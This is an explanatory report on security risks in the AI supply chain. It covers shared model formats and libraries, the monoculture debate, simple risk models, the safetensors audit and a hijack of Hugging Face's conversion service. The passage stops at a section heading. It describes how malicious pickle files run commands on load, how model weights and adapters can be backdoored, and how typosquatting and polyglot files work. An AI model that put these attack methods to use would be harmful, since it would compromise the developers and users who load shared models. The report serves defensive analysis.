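# Standardisation in AI development and supply chain security: do common formats and frameworks reduce or spread risk?

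## What is standardised in AI development, and how does an attack travel through its supply chain?

An AI supply chain is everything that a developer obtains from others to build, distribute or run an AI system, including training data, software libraries, finished models, hardware and hosted services. Standardisation happens when many separate developers adopt the same formats, programs and rules for handling those parts. The two grow together because a part is worth reusing only if it works with the developer's other parts. For example, a company can download another laboratory's model, load it with a free library and connect it to a chat window in one afternoon, because both organisations adopted the same file format and software, mostly without discussing it.

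The arrangement also allows supply chain attacks, which reach victims through a component they obtain from someone else, so the attacker need not break into the victim's own network first. *AI Supply Chain Compromise*, an entry in the US non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, lists hardware, data, software and the model itself as possible starting points, and notes that some attackers will need further access to complete the attack.

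*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) measures how much outside software AI systems depend on, using 48 open-source projects that together fill every role in a working system. All 48 have documented use in production. They declare 4,664 direct dependencies, meaning other pieces of software they need in order to work. Those have dependencies of their own, which brings the total to 11,508 packages. The dependencies contain nearly four lines of code for every line in the 48 projects. No single company runs exactly this collection, but the count is probably low for these projects, since it leaves out graphics drivers and the indirect dependencies of components written in C and C++.

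A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can exploit to make a system do what its owner did not intend. A CVE is a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. OpenSSF's *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)* explains that the number lets people be sure they are discussing the same flaw. A patch is a software change that removes the flaw, and it protects only those who install it. Arbitrary code execution is an attacker's ability to run commands of their choice on the victim's machine.

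### From training code to a company's server

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters (the weights) for anyone to download. The developer writes the training code on top of a framework, usually PyTorch, which is a library that supplies the common operations of machine learning. *When Secure Isn't* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey of Python developers in which 60% of respondents used PyTorch. PyTorch runs on top of graphics drivers and a library for passing data between processors, often inside a ready-made container image, a bundle of software that runs the same way on any machine. Much of the training data also comes from outside sources.

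An attacker who alters one of the packages can run code on the training machines. Altering the data is slower and harder to notice. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint guidance from the cyber security agencies of eight countries, warns of models that behave normally until a hidden trigger appears in their input. A reviewer can find tampering in a script by reading it, but not in a model's weights, because inspecting the numbers does not reveal how the model will behave, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out.

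After training, a program must save the model to a file using a serialization format, which is a set of rules for writing the model and reading it back. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a saver on the developer's side and a loader on the user's, which must agree on the format. Pickle, Python's general-purpose format, can run code while a file is loading, whereas safetensors holds only arrays of numbers and a short text header. An attacker who alters a pickle file can therefore try to run any code they choose on every machine that loads it. Even with safetensors, an attacker can change the model's behaviour by altering the numbers in the file.

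A published model is normally a folder containing the weights, settings files and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model works on. Some folders also include Python code or an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts a base model. An attacker can tamper with any of these. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the example of a malicious adapter that changes what a model does while leaving the base weights unchanged.

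The developer then uploads the folder to a model hub, a website for publishing and downloading models. The dominant hub, Hugging Face, hosts more than two million models. An attacker can publish a malicious model there under a name that closely resembles a popular one (typosquatting), or steal the credentials of a trusted account and replace its files. How far the attack spreads depends on who builds on the file. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) traces the reuse of a small text classifier with more than 655,000 downloads, which a security database lists because its pickle file could run code. The study found references to the model in 449 code repositories. Developers had trained 24 further models from it, some in the same risky format, and 82 public applications on Hugging Face used it. The listing doesn't prove that anyone planted an attack, and Kellas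 and colleagues show that scanners also flag harmless files, but a planted file would spread by the same routes.

To use the model, a company's engineer writes a few lines of code that name it, and a loading library downloads the model's folder and reassembles its contents. Hugging Face's Transformers is a leading example. Both the library and any Python code that the model's publisher put in the folder come from outside the company. Transformers is designed to run the publisher's code only with the user's consent.

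A company with thousands of users needs serving software, which keeps the model in memory and answers many requests at once. Hugging Face's *Serve CLI*, a page of the Transformers documentation, recommends vLLM, SGLang or TGI for large deployments. According to vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server*, the program can start from just a model's name on the hub, and by default it applies a settings file from the model's folder. Whoever controls that folder therefore chooses some of the server's defaults. Many operators install serving software as a container image, which attackers can also target. MITRE's *Container Registry* describes an attacker who overwrites an image under its existing name, after which automated systems fetch the replacement.

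The gateway comes last. It is a program that passes requests from the company's applications to whichever model should answer them, either the company's own or a commercial one. The gateway LiteLLM offers a single interface to more than 100 providers and stores the company's access keys for them. Malicious code in a gateway can therefore steal the keys and read the traffic. Early in 2026, attackers published a backdoored release of LiteLLM that stole cloud credentials.

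### Five kinds of standard

Along this route, and around it, developers rely on five kinds of common ground.

| Kind | What it settles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| File formats | How a model is laid out on disk | pickle, safetensors |
| Shared software | Which program does the work | PyTorch, Transformers, vLLM |
| Protocols between programs | How one program sends requests to another | OpenAI's interface for chat models |
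| Records about components | How to describe a part, its origin or its flaws | bills of materials, CVE entries |
| Requirements on organisations | How a company should manage its work | ISO/IEC 42001 |

PyTorch is a program, and it acts as a standard only because so many people use it that others write their software to work with it. Records and requirements are standards in the ordinary sense, but they aren't used to move models from one place to another. A bill of materials, for example, is a machine-readable list of a system's components. NCSC New Zealand advises organisations to demand one and keep it up to date, for AI as well as for ordinary software. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, and a company can comply with it using any file format.

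### Why the common formats are mostly de facto standards

ISO and IEC, two of the main international standards bodies, define a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". Standards of this kind are formal, while de facto standards become common through use, without any such decision. Nearly every format and program between the training code and the gateway is a de facto standard. The clearest example is pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects, which PyTorch adopted and which spread along with PyTorch.

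This is partly because formal standardisation is slow. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), who interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, report in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* that ISO standards take between 18 and 36 months to develop. Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022. An ISO process started that month would have finished in March 2024 at the earliest, seven months after the release of GGUF, a rival format for running language models quickly.

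Companies adopt standards that make products work together with little prompting because they benefit from them, but standards meant to protect other people generally need backing from a regulator or a large customer. Roberts and Ziosi see little demand for formal compatibility standards in advanced AI, except for open-source models, whose developers needed common formats and made their own. Similarly, ISO tried to write the internet's technical standards but lost out to a newer, more agile body. The interviews were about fairness in language models, though, so they bear on file formats only indirectly.

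De facto standards still have owners, and owning one brings influence. *Why Companies “Democratise” Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of why firms hand AI software to independent foundations, lists influence over industry standards as one motive. Safetensors moved to a foundation in April 2026, when its trademark, code repository and governance passed to the Linux Foundation, which already hosted PyTorch and vLLM, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). Hugging Face's two core maintainers still lead the daily work. The format did not change and remains a de facto standard.

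### What "using the same standard" can mean

Two companies that use the same standard may share only a written description of how something should work. They may also run the same program or get their files from the same place. These situations are very different for security.

OpenAI's Chat Completions interface is a shared specification that OpenAI designed for its own service. Willison (2026) observes in *Open Responses* that so many other products have cloned it that it became a natural candidate for a common standard. vLLM accepts requests in that form using code that OpenAI did not write, so a programming mistake in OpenAI's servers does not reappear in vLLM. Only a weakness in the design of the interface would affect both. In January 2026, a group that included Hugging Face, vLLM and OpenRouter launched Open Responses, a vendor-neutral specification derived from a newer OpenAI interface,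 with tests for checking whether a server follows it. Willison also wanted tests for the programs that send the requests, which is reasonable because two programmers can follow the same specification and write programs that behave differently.

Shared code ties AI projects together more closely than a shared format does. On 1 September 2026 CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities, published *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk*, which describes the flaw CVE-2026-80047. Transformers should ask the user before it downloads Python code from a model's folder. In versions 4.49.0 through 5.8.1, one function saved the file to disk before asking, and the file stayed there even if the user refused. The library still would not run the file without consent, so the flaw does not by itself allow arbitrary code execution,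 but CERT/CC warned that a later load of a trusted model might pick up the leftover file. Every installation of those versions had this flaw, whatever format the weights were in. CERT/CC knew of no patch when it published.

A shared distributor or operator can be a risk even when the specification and the code are both sound. Someone who takes over a trusted account on the Hugging Face hub can replace one valid safetensors file with another, and the loading software will read the new one without error. Nguyen and colleagues started with 16,977 models on the hub that a security database had flagged, and found that outside projects used 3,757 of them, across more than 5,000 code repositories.

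A company can use a common specification without relying on common code or a common distributor. It might keep its own copies of safetensors files and load them with software it wrote itself, in which case a later break-in at the hub would not affect those copies. Few companies do this. Hugging Face created safetensors, maintains Transformers and runs the hub, so an engineer who downloads a model in the usual way depends on all three in a few lines of code. Problems in each are still fixed differently. A weakness in a specification persists until its users agree on a revision and rewrite their programs, while a flaw in code persists until each user installs the patch. A hub can withdraw a bad file in minutes, but it can't remove the file from machines that have already downloaded it.

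## Why can a shared component be safer and more dangerous at once?

If a hundred companies rely on the same component, a flaw in it puts all of them at risk, but one patch can also protect them all. Security researchers have argued for more than twenty years about which effect is larger. They call a population of computers that mostly run identical software a monoculture, a word borrowed from farming, where it means growing a single crop. The danger is common-mode failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a flaw.

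### The case against monoculture

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) made the best-known case against monoculture, focusing on Microsoft Windows, which accounted for 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. A trade association that had already campaigned against Microsoft published the report, but said in its introduction that it and the seven authors had reached their conclusions independently.

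They argued that an attack threatens a whole society if it hits something unique, such as the computers that handle emergency calls, or if it spreads from machine to machine without stopping. Governments can concentrate their defences around the few unique targets. Spreading attacks are harder to stop because they depend on machines being similar. The Nimda and Slammer worms (malicious programs that copy themselves across a network) spread quickly because the next computer was largely predictable.

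Backup machines don't solve this problem. A second server protects a company when the first breaks down at random, but if both run the same software, the same attack works on both. Patches only partly solve it, because many machines go unpatched. The patch for the flaw that Slammer exploited was six months old when the worm struck. Geer and colleagues concluded that only diversity would limit the damage, and proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the computers in a government or a critical industry.

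They had no objection to standards, and wanted governments to make Microsoft publish its interface specifications so that other companies could write replacements for parts of Windows and Office. OpenAI's chat interface, which vLLM and others have implemented in their own code, is close to what they asked for. PyTorch looks more like what they feared, though its code is public.

Companies may choose the same software more often than is good for them as a group. *Monoculture*, a 2004 blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), uses the term "monoculture penalty" for the extra risk of using a popular product. Attackers prefer common products, and an infection spreads faster when most of the machines it reaches run the same software. A company choosing software can take its own penalty into account, but it has no reason to consider the small increase in risk that its choice imposes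 on everyone else. Compatibility may still be worth the added risk, according to the post.

### The case for sharing

Schneier, one of the seven authors, later found three flaws in the argument. *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010) points out that the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of its more than one billion possible victims, because computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, settings and updates. Diversity also costs money and takes expertise, and Schneier thought one operating system locked down by experts was far more secure than two set up by less expert staff. Finally, a company that buys from two or three suppliers doesn't get much diversity for its money.

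The point about expertise applies most directly to AI software. An audit of a library costs about the same whether one company uses it or a hundred do, so a hundred companies that share a library can afford a much better audit. They also need only one person to find a flaw and one team to fix it. For example, each file format needs a parser, the code that reads a file into memory, and attackers look for malformed files that the parser handles wrongly. Ten companies with ten private formats would need at least ten parsers, and few people outside each company would test them.

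How much an audit achieves depends on how much the auditors have to read. In the comments under the Princeton post, one reader noted that security specialists prefer a few standard protocols that everyone studies to a separate protocol for each company. Another replied that a protocol takes a few pages to specify, whereas an operating system would need at least a book. Safetensors, with its arrays and short header, is close to a protocol in size, while PyTorch is much closer to an operating system.

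### Which attacks a monoculture helps against

Cornell computer scientists Ken Birman and Fred Schneider argued that whether a shared component is safer or more dangerous depends on the kind of attack. In October 2007 they held a workshop on a US Air Force plan to put nearly the same software on every new desktop computer. Their report, Schneider (2008), *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, sorts attacks by who introduced the weakness.

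| Attack | Source of the weakness | Identical systems | Diverse systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Settings that an administrator or user got wrong | Safer: experts can prepare one setup carefully | Some machine probably has bad settings |
| Technology | A design or programming mistake in the software | One exploit works everywhere | One exploit works on some machines |
| Trust | A machine that relies on another without good reason | Fewer different flaws to choose from | More ways in, and the attacker can move on from any of them |

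The participants believed, without data to confirm it, that configuration attacks were the most common, and the report advised the Air Force to go ahead. Once the settings were sound, the participants expected attackers to turn to mistakes in the software itself, where identical systems are weakest. The report's answer was automated diversity, in which everyone runs the same product but the operating system arranges each program's memory at random. An exploit that depends on a particular arrangement then usually crashes the program instead of taking it over. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, called the combination of monoculture and automated diversity "a very sensible defense".

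That defence does less for AI software. The 2008 report notes that the technique did not handle interpreted languages, and Python is one. Scrambling memory also doesn't stop attacks that use a feature as its designers intended, such as a pickle file that runs commands while loading, because they don't need a memory error. Birman and Schneider described successful standards as a form of monoculture, and were most worried about standards that let one computer send code for another to run. They had web-based email in mind, but pickle also fits the description.

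### Do separately written programs fail separately?

Diversity helps only if different programs have different flaws. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They studied N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and the system takes a majority vote on the output. Engineers were already using a two-program variant in the flap controls of the Airbus A310.

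Twenty-seven students at two universities worked from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. Each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Once a program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its answers with those of a reference program.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. Let pᵢ be the failure rate of program i. If failures are independent, the chance that no program fails on a given test is

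P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

The chance that exactly one program fails, P₁, is the sum over all 27 programs of the chance that that program fails and the other 26 do not. The chance that two or more fail together is therefore 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the students' failure rates, this formula gives about 126 such tests in a million. The researchers counted 1,255, ten times as many, and eight programs failed at once on two of those tests.

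About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, the students had to work out whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student checked for only one of the two angles. Students at different universities also made some of the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working independently go wrong in the same places.

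Knight and Leveson acknowledged that their experiment covered a single problem and that the longest program had about 1,000 lines. They concluded only that voting might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment anyway, and the two complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their critics had misdescribed it.

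*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. The study used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the agents made the same geometric mistake of using the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them. Switching to another company's agent often made no difference. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems in which both failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

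Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures, and the other two programs in a group could usually outvote it. At the 95th percentile, the count fell only from 429 to 419, because voting can't correct a mistake that most of the programs in a group share.

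Both experiments used random inputs, whereas attackers choose theirs. An input that breaks several programs may almost never come up by chance, but an attacker who finds it can send it to every user of those programs. The overlap is therefore a bigger problem for security than these counts suggest.

### One hundred firms

Suppose 100 firms all use the same component. Attackers exploit it in a given year with probability q, and when they do, they compromise all 100 firms. Now suppose instead that the firms are split evenly across ten components, and that attackers exploit each one independently with a probability of 5% a year.

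If q is also 5%, both arrangements produce an average of five victims a year. With one component, no firms are compromised in 95 years out of 100, and all 100 firms are compromised in the other five. With ten components, some firms are compromised in about 40% of years, but usually only ten, and more than 20 are compromised in only about 1% of years. The standard deviation of the yearly number of victims is 100 × √(0.05 × 0.95) = 21.8 firms for the shared component and 10 × √(10 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 6.9 for the ten.

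Now suppose that the extra scrutiny a shared component receives cuts q to 1%.

| | One component, q = 5% | One component, q = 1% | Ten components, 5% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected victims | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Chance of any victims | 5% | 1% | 40% |
| Chance that all 100 fall | 5% | 1% | about 1 in 10 trillion |
| Standard deviation (firms) | 21.8 | 9.9 | 6.9 |
| Expected harm, if harm is victims squared | 500 | 100 | 72.5 |

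If each victim adds the same amount of harm, sharing is better whenever q is below 5%. But the hundredth victim may add more harm than the first, for example because the specialists who clean up after attacks are already busy, or because customers have no unaffected supplier left. In the last row of the table, harm grows with the square of the number of victims. The expected harm is then q × 100² for the shared component. For the ten components, it is the variance of the number of victims plus the square of the mean, or 47.5 + 25 = 72.5. At q = 1%, sharing therefore causes more expected harm (100 versus 72.5), even though it produces a fifth as many victims on average. Sharing is better only if q is below 0.725%, about a seventh of the risk of each smaller component. If harm grew with the cube, q would have to be below about 0.13%.

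### Where the simple model breaks down

Attackers prefer popular targets, so q should rise with market share. Suppose the shared component attracts as many attempts as the ten smaller ones combined, and each attempt is as likely to succeed as before. Its annual risk is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, which means 40 victims a year. Better defences would have to cut the success rate of attacks to a tenth to bring that back to five victims, and to about a seventieth for sharing to do less harm when harm grows with the square of the number of victims. Popularity also brings more reviewers, so the net effect could go either way. *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope* (Geer, 2005) cites work by Sean Gorman in which the danger rose sharply once a single platform reached 43% of the machines communicating with each other.

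Copied code weakens the case for splitting. Developers of AI serving software, for instance, have copied flawed code from one another's projects. Suppose that one percentage point of each small component's 5% risk comes from a passage that all ten projects copied. The average is still five victims a year, but all ten components now fail together in one year in a hundred, which raises the expected harm from 72.5 to about 155. The shared component's expected harm at q = 1% is still 100, so sharing is again less harmful than splitting.

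Firms also use many components, and an attacker has to break only one of them. If a firm uses y components and attackers exploit each with probability x, the chance that at least one is exploited is 1 − (1 − x)ʸ. Geer applied this formula to company computers and found that a business with 5,000 of them is more likely than not to have an infection once the risk per user reaches 1 in 7,200.

Suppose each of the 100 firms needs ten components that do different jobs. If they all use the same ten, each with a 1% chance of being compromised, a firm's risk is just under 10%. If they choose among less thoroughly reviewed alternatives for every job, each with a 5% chance, a firm's risk is 40%. Diversity across the industry does little to protect a firm that an attacker can enter through any of ten components. This time sharing causes less expected harm even when harm grows with the square of the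 number of firms compromised: 956, against at least 1,600 however the firms mix their components.

Real systems need far more than ten packages. If each package had only a 1 in 16,600 chance of being compromised in a year, and those risks were independent, a firm that ran all 11,508 packages behind the projects that Cesarano and Monperrus studied would have an even chance of at least one compromise that year. At that scale, lowering the risk of each package matters more than ensuring that other firms use different ones.

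### What would have to be measured for AI

To apply the model to AI, researchers would need to know how many organisations run each component, how often attackers exploit it, and how that rate changes with popularity and with review. They would also need to know how much code the alternatives share and how quickly harm grows with the number of victims. Most published work on concentration in AI does not measure these quantities.

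*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents, mostly news articles, press releases and company blogs, to map which organisations supply, fund or work with each other. Among 3,677 companies, the best-connected 10% hold about 80% of the ties. Computing hardware is the most concentrated part, and concentration has generally risen since the end of 2023. However, the search started from 36 large model providers, which makes them look more central. The map also counts reported relationships, so it can't show how many companies load pickle files or run the same version of PyTorch.

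The OECD treats concentration as a question of competition. Its *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* (2025) covers physical infrastructure, especially advanced chips, and what competition authorities can do about it. *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026), a later OECD brief, reports that data on market shares are hard to obtain. It also describes the lead in model quality and price as highly contested, with companies staying in front for only a few months. This is good for competition but is little evidence of security, because rival open-weight models often use the same file format and serving software, which gives an attacker a common target.

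Recent work applying the monoculture argument to AI is mostly about shared models. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that financial firms which build on the same few models share a dependency that none of them can see or control alone, and notes that the UK's Financial Policy Committee has identified this as a possible systemic risk. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that several agents built on one model can all make the same mistake, and that people may take their agreement for confirmation.

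*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance and the Character of Cyber Conflict* (2025) raises the possibility that programs from separate organisations will grow more similar if the same few AI systems write them, though it suggests that telling those systems to vary their work might be enough to prevent this. When Ron and colleagues varied the model and the programming language instead, much of the overlap remained. Reviews may not catch the flaws these programs share. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that a model that tends to overlook a certain kind of vulnerability will overlook it when writing, reviewing and testing the code.

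The exploitation rate, q, may be the hardest number to measure. If q is 1% a year, attackers would exploit a component about once a century, so a few years of records can't distinguish 1% from 0.7%. In the 100-firm example, the choice between sharing and splitting depends on that difference. Independence is no easier to establish. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, argues that no experiment can justify assuming independence when failures are extremely rare.

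Researchers could learn more by pooling the records of many components and comparing how often attackers exploit popular and obscure ones. To do this, they would need to count each component's actual users. Nguyen and colleagues made a start by tracing one text classifier through hundreds of code repositories, but private deployments do not appear in public repositories.

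## What does a safer model file format prevent, and how widely is it used?

A safer format stops one kind of attack, in which a model file runs an attacker's commands on the machine that loads it. Pickle allows this attack because a pickle file is a small program. Python objects can contain almost anything, including types that developers define themselves, so pickle saves instructions for rebuilding an object rather than a description of it.

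### How a pickle file runs code

Python's pickle module includes a simple interpreter that carries out these instructions in order. It keeps its intermediate results on a stack, a pile where it adds and removes items at the top. Following the account that Kellas and colleagues give, loading a model goes roughly like this:

1. An import instruction gives the name of a class or function, and the interpreter fetches it from the Python libraries on the user's machine.
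2. Other instructions put values on the stack, such as a file name or a list of numbers.
3. A call instruction takes the function and the values off the stack, runs the function on those values and puts the result back.
4. Further instructions fill in the object's attributes, such as its weights.
5. A stop instruction ends the program, and the object on top of the stack becomes the loaded model.

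Legitimate model files also use the call instruction. A library developer can attach a rebuilding function to a class, such as one that reads the weights from a separate file each time someone loads the model. However, the interpreter will fetch any function that Python can import, including some standard functions that run operating system commands, so an attacker can write a file that names one of these and supplies a command.

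The command runs during loading, before the user asks the model to do anything. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) demonstrated this in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, using a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They inserted a harmless command near the start of the saved model to list the files in the current folder. The instructions for building the network still followed, so a victim could get a working model and have no reason for suspicion.

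Security researchers have publicised the danger since at least 2011. A patch can't simply remove it, because legitimate files also need to call functions. PyTorch's saving function and two other Python formats, Dill and Joblib, build on pickle and have the same problem.

Researchers disagree about how many other formats are dangerous. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli list safetensors as the only safe one among the common formats they compared. But their attack on ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, works only if the victim also runs code hidden in the file's metadata. Kellas and colleagues knew of no real attacks through ONNX, whereas almost all the malicious models that researchers have found on Hugging Face use pickle.

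### What safetensors stores

A safetensors file has three parts. Suppose that a developer saves a single array called "embeddings", with 10 rows and 100 columns of 32-bit numbers. Each number takes four bytes, so the file could look like this:

| Part | Size | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Header length | 8 bytes | The number 71 |
| Header | 71 bytes | `{"embeddings":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[10,100],"data_offsets":[0,4000]}}` |
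| Data | 4,000 bytes | The 1,000 numbers, one after another |

The header uses JSON, a common text format for structured data. It gives each array's name, number type and shape, and the positions in the data where the array starts and ends. The loader checks that these agree. For example, a 10 × 100 array of 4-byte numbers must take up 4,000 bytes. The loader also rejects any header above 100 MB. PyTorch's *Safetensors*, the project's official page, says this limit protects against malformed files that would use up the machine's memory.

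The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function. An attacker who controls every byte of the file can choose the names, shapes and numbers, but can't use them to make a correctly written loader run a command. This prevents the class of attack that pickle allows, although attackers can still look for mistakes in the loader or the code around it.

The drawback is that a safetensors file holds only part of a model. It can't store the architecture (the description of how the layers fit together), or the functions and training state that a PyTorch file can include. The user's software usually gets the architecture from a settings file and a library such as Transformers, and sometimes from Python code that the publisher put in the model's folder. Some developers use pickle to store what safetensors can't. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1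 with an extra pickle file that recorded the training settings, although the original developers had released all three models as safetensors.

The format also makes loading faster. Because the header gives the position of every array, a program can read one array without loading the rest, or map the data straight from disk into memory. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that loading is around 100 times faster on an ordinary processor. This speed probably helped the format spread, since developers benefit from it even if no one attacks them. In one discussion about converting a model, a developer wrote that the point was "not so much in the 'precaution'" as in the loading time.

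### What the auditors found

Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the AI company Stability AI commissioned an outside audit before making safetensors a default. Two consultants from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on the library in March 2023. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reported ten problems, three of medium severity and none of high. It rated the library's memory safety as strong but its checks on incoming data as weak.

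One of the medium-severity problems was that the loader accepted files with extra data at the end. An attacker could therefore make a polyglot, a file that is valid in two formats at once. For example, one program might load the file as a harmless safetensors model while another loaded it as a backdoored model in the format of the Keras framework. The auditors demonstrated this kind of file by publishing their report as a PDF that was also a valid ZIP archive containing four polyglots. Hugging Face changed the loader to reject files with anything after the last array.

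Another problem came from the specification. JSON's rules don't specify what a program should do if the same name appears twice in a header. Hugging Face's loader rejected such files, Python's standard JSON reader keeps the last entry, and a popular reader for the Go language keeps the first. Two programs could therefore load different weights from the same file. This is a risk even when developers' loaders share no code, because the ambiguity is in the format.

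Hugging Face improved the documentation. The auditors had also recommended replacing JSON in the next version, and adding a signature and a version number before the format spread further. The header is still JSON in 2026. Hugging Face also followed their suggestion to reject arrays with no elements, but soon reversed the change because PyTorch and other libraries produce such arrays and users would have been unable to load existing models. Compatibility already limited what Hugging Face could fix when Safetensors was less than a year old.

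By the end of April 2023, the auditors counted nine of the ten problems as resolved. EleutherAI announced that the audit had found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution, but acknowledged that no audit can prove there are none. The audit was only a week's work by two people, though the library it covered was also small.

EleutherAI's summary left out a problem with the script that converts PyTorch files to safetensors. The script loaded the old file without restricting what pickle could do, so a malicious model could take over the machine converting it. The auditors didn't know whether Hugging Face ran the script on its own hub, so they left the severity undetermined. They recommended a warning in the short term and a restricted way of loading in the long term. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation prompt, and the auditors marked the problem as resolved.

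### How the conversion service became a way in

Hugging Face ran the script as a free online service. Anyone could enter the name of a public model, including someone else's. The service loaded the PyTorch file and made a safetensors copy. A bot account then offered the copy to the model's owner as a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or ignore.

In February 2024, the security company HiddenLayer showed in *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* that a malicious model could take over this service. Its researchers submitted a model containing test code, which ran inside the service and contacted an outside server. The warning prompt didn't prevent this, because it appeared only when a person ran the script from a command line. According to the service's own code, the bot's access token was available where the test code ran. The researchers didn't take the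 token, but an attacker could have used it to send pull requests in the bot's name to any model on the hub.

They also built an imitation of the service and found that changes made by one visitor remained for the next. If the real service behaved the same way, an attacker could have altered every model converted afterwards. The altered copies would have been valid safetensors files with different numbers, so neither a format check nor a scan for malicious code would have caught them.

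By then the bot had made 42,657 contributions. HiddenLayer looked at the ten most downloaded models from Google and the ten from Microsoft. Those that had accepted a change from the bot had a combined 16.3 million downloads in the previous month. HiddenLayer sells AI security products, so it had a commercial interest in the finding. It did not report any abuse of the service but couldn't rule it out, and it contacted Hugging Face before publishing. In *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025) saw a sudden burst of conversions in late March and suspect that Hugging Face released a repaired version then.

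The service made a safety measure a shared point of failure. Model owners who ran the script themselves would have risked their own machines and accounts, but the service loaded strangers' files in the same environment as a token that owners across the hub trusted. Hugging Face could have reduced this risk and kept the benefits of a common converter by loading each file in a separate, temporary environment without access to the token.

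### Who converted their models

Many older models got their safetensors files through this service. Casey and colleagues followed 1,032 Hugging Face repositories (model folders with their histories) that existed before safetensors and whose owners were still updating them in 2024. They found 418 commits (recorded changes) that added a safetensors file. In 95.7% of these, the owner was accepting a pull request from the conversion tool. Of the repositories that converted, 98.7% also kept the old PyTorch file.

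Most owners ignored the tool, however. By August 2024 it had opened 43,596 pull requests across the hub, of which 83.5% were still open. Owners had merged 13.9%, though the share they merged rose from 12.7% of requests made in 2023 to 30.6% of those made in 2024. Hugging Face's own staff merged 93% of the requests they received.

Strangers could request a conversion, so some of the open requests probably went to people who had stopped maintaining their models. An open request therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the owner distrusted the format. Casey and colleagues found only 27 requests in which developers had a real discussion. Their main worry was whether the conversion had changed the model, and a few people reported files that crashed or gave worse results.

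The data end in 2024, and none of the 1,032 repositories was created after safetensors was released, but the figures help explain why so many pickle files remain on the hub next to safer copies. Transformers loads the safetensors copy when there is one, so its users may never load the older PyTorch file, but programs that look for that file will still load it.

### Loading old files with fewer powers

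PyTorch's developers instead added weights-only loading, which works with existing files. It keeps the pickle format but replaces the interpreter with a stricter one that can import only a short list of functions and classes. The list covers what an ordinary PyTorch model needs. If a file requires anything else, loading stops with an error.

PyTorch introduced this restriction as an option in version 1.13. Its developers began warning users in version 2.4 and made it the default in version 2.6, according to their post *BC-Breaking Change*. The post calls the old behaviour "inherently unsafe" and gives an attack on large computing clusters by an intern at ByteDance as a recent example. Developers who trust a file can still turn the restriction off.

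Making weights-only loading the default protects users who upgrade, even if they have never heard of the problem. But it also breaks models that need functions it doesn't allow. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 of the most downloaded repositories that offered only pickle files, and found that 219 of them (15.4%) contained at least one model that weights-only loading would refuse. Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads a month. The functions their models needed often came from well-known libraries, including NumPy and Transformers.

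Some library developers respond by turning the protection off for their users. The language library flair does this because its models need functions that PyTorch's list doesn't include. Someone who loads a flair model in the recommended way therefore gets the old, unrestricted behaviour, perhaps without knowing it. Weights-only loading is also more complicated than reading a safetensors file, and in January 2026 PyTorch's developers fixed a flaw in weights-only loading that could corrupt memory, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026).

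### PickleBall: a separate list for each library

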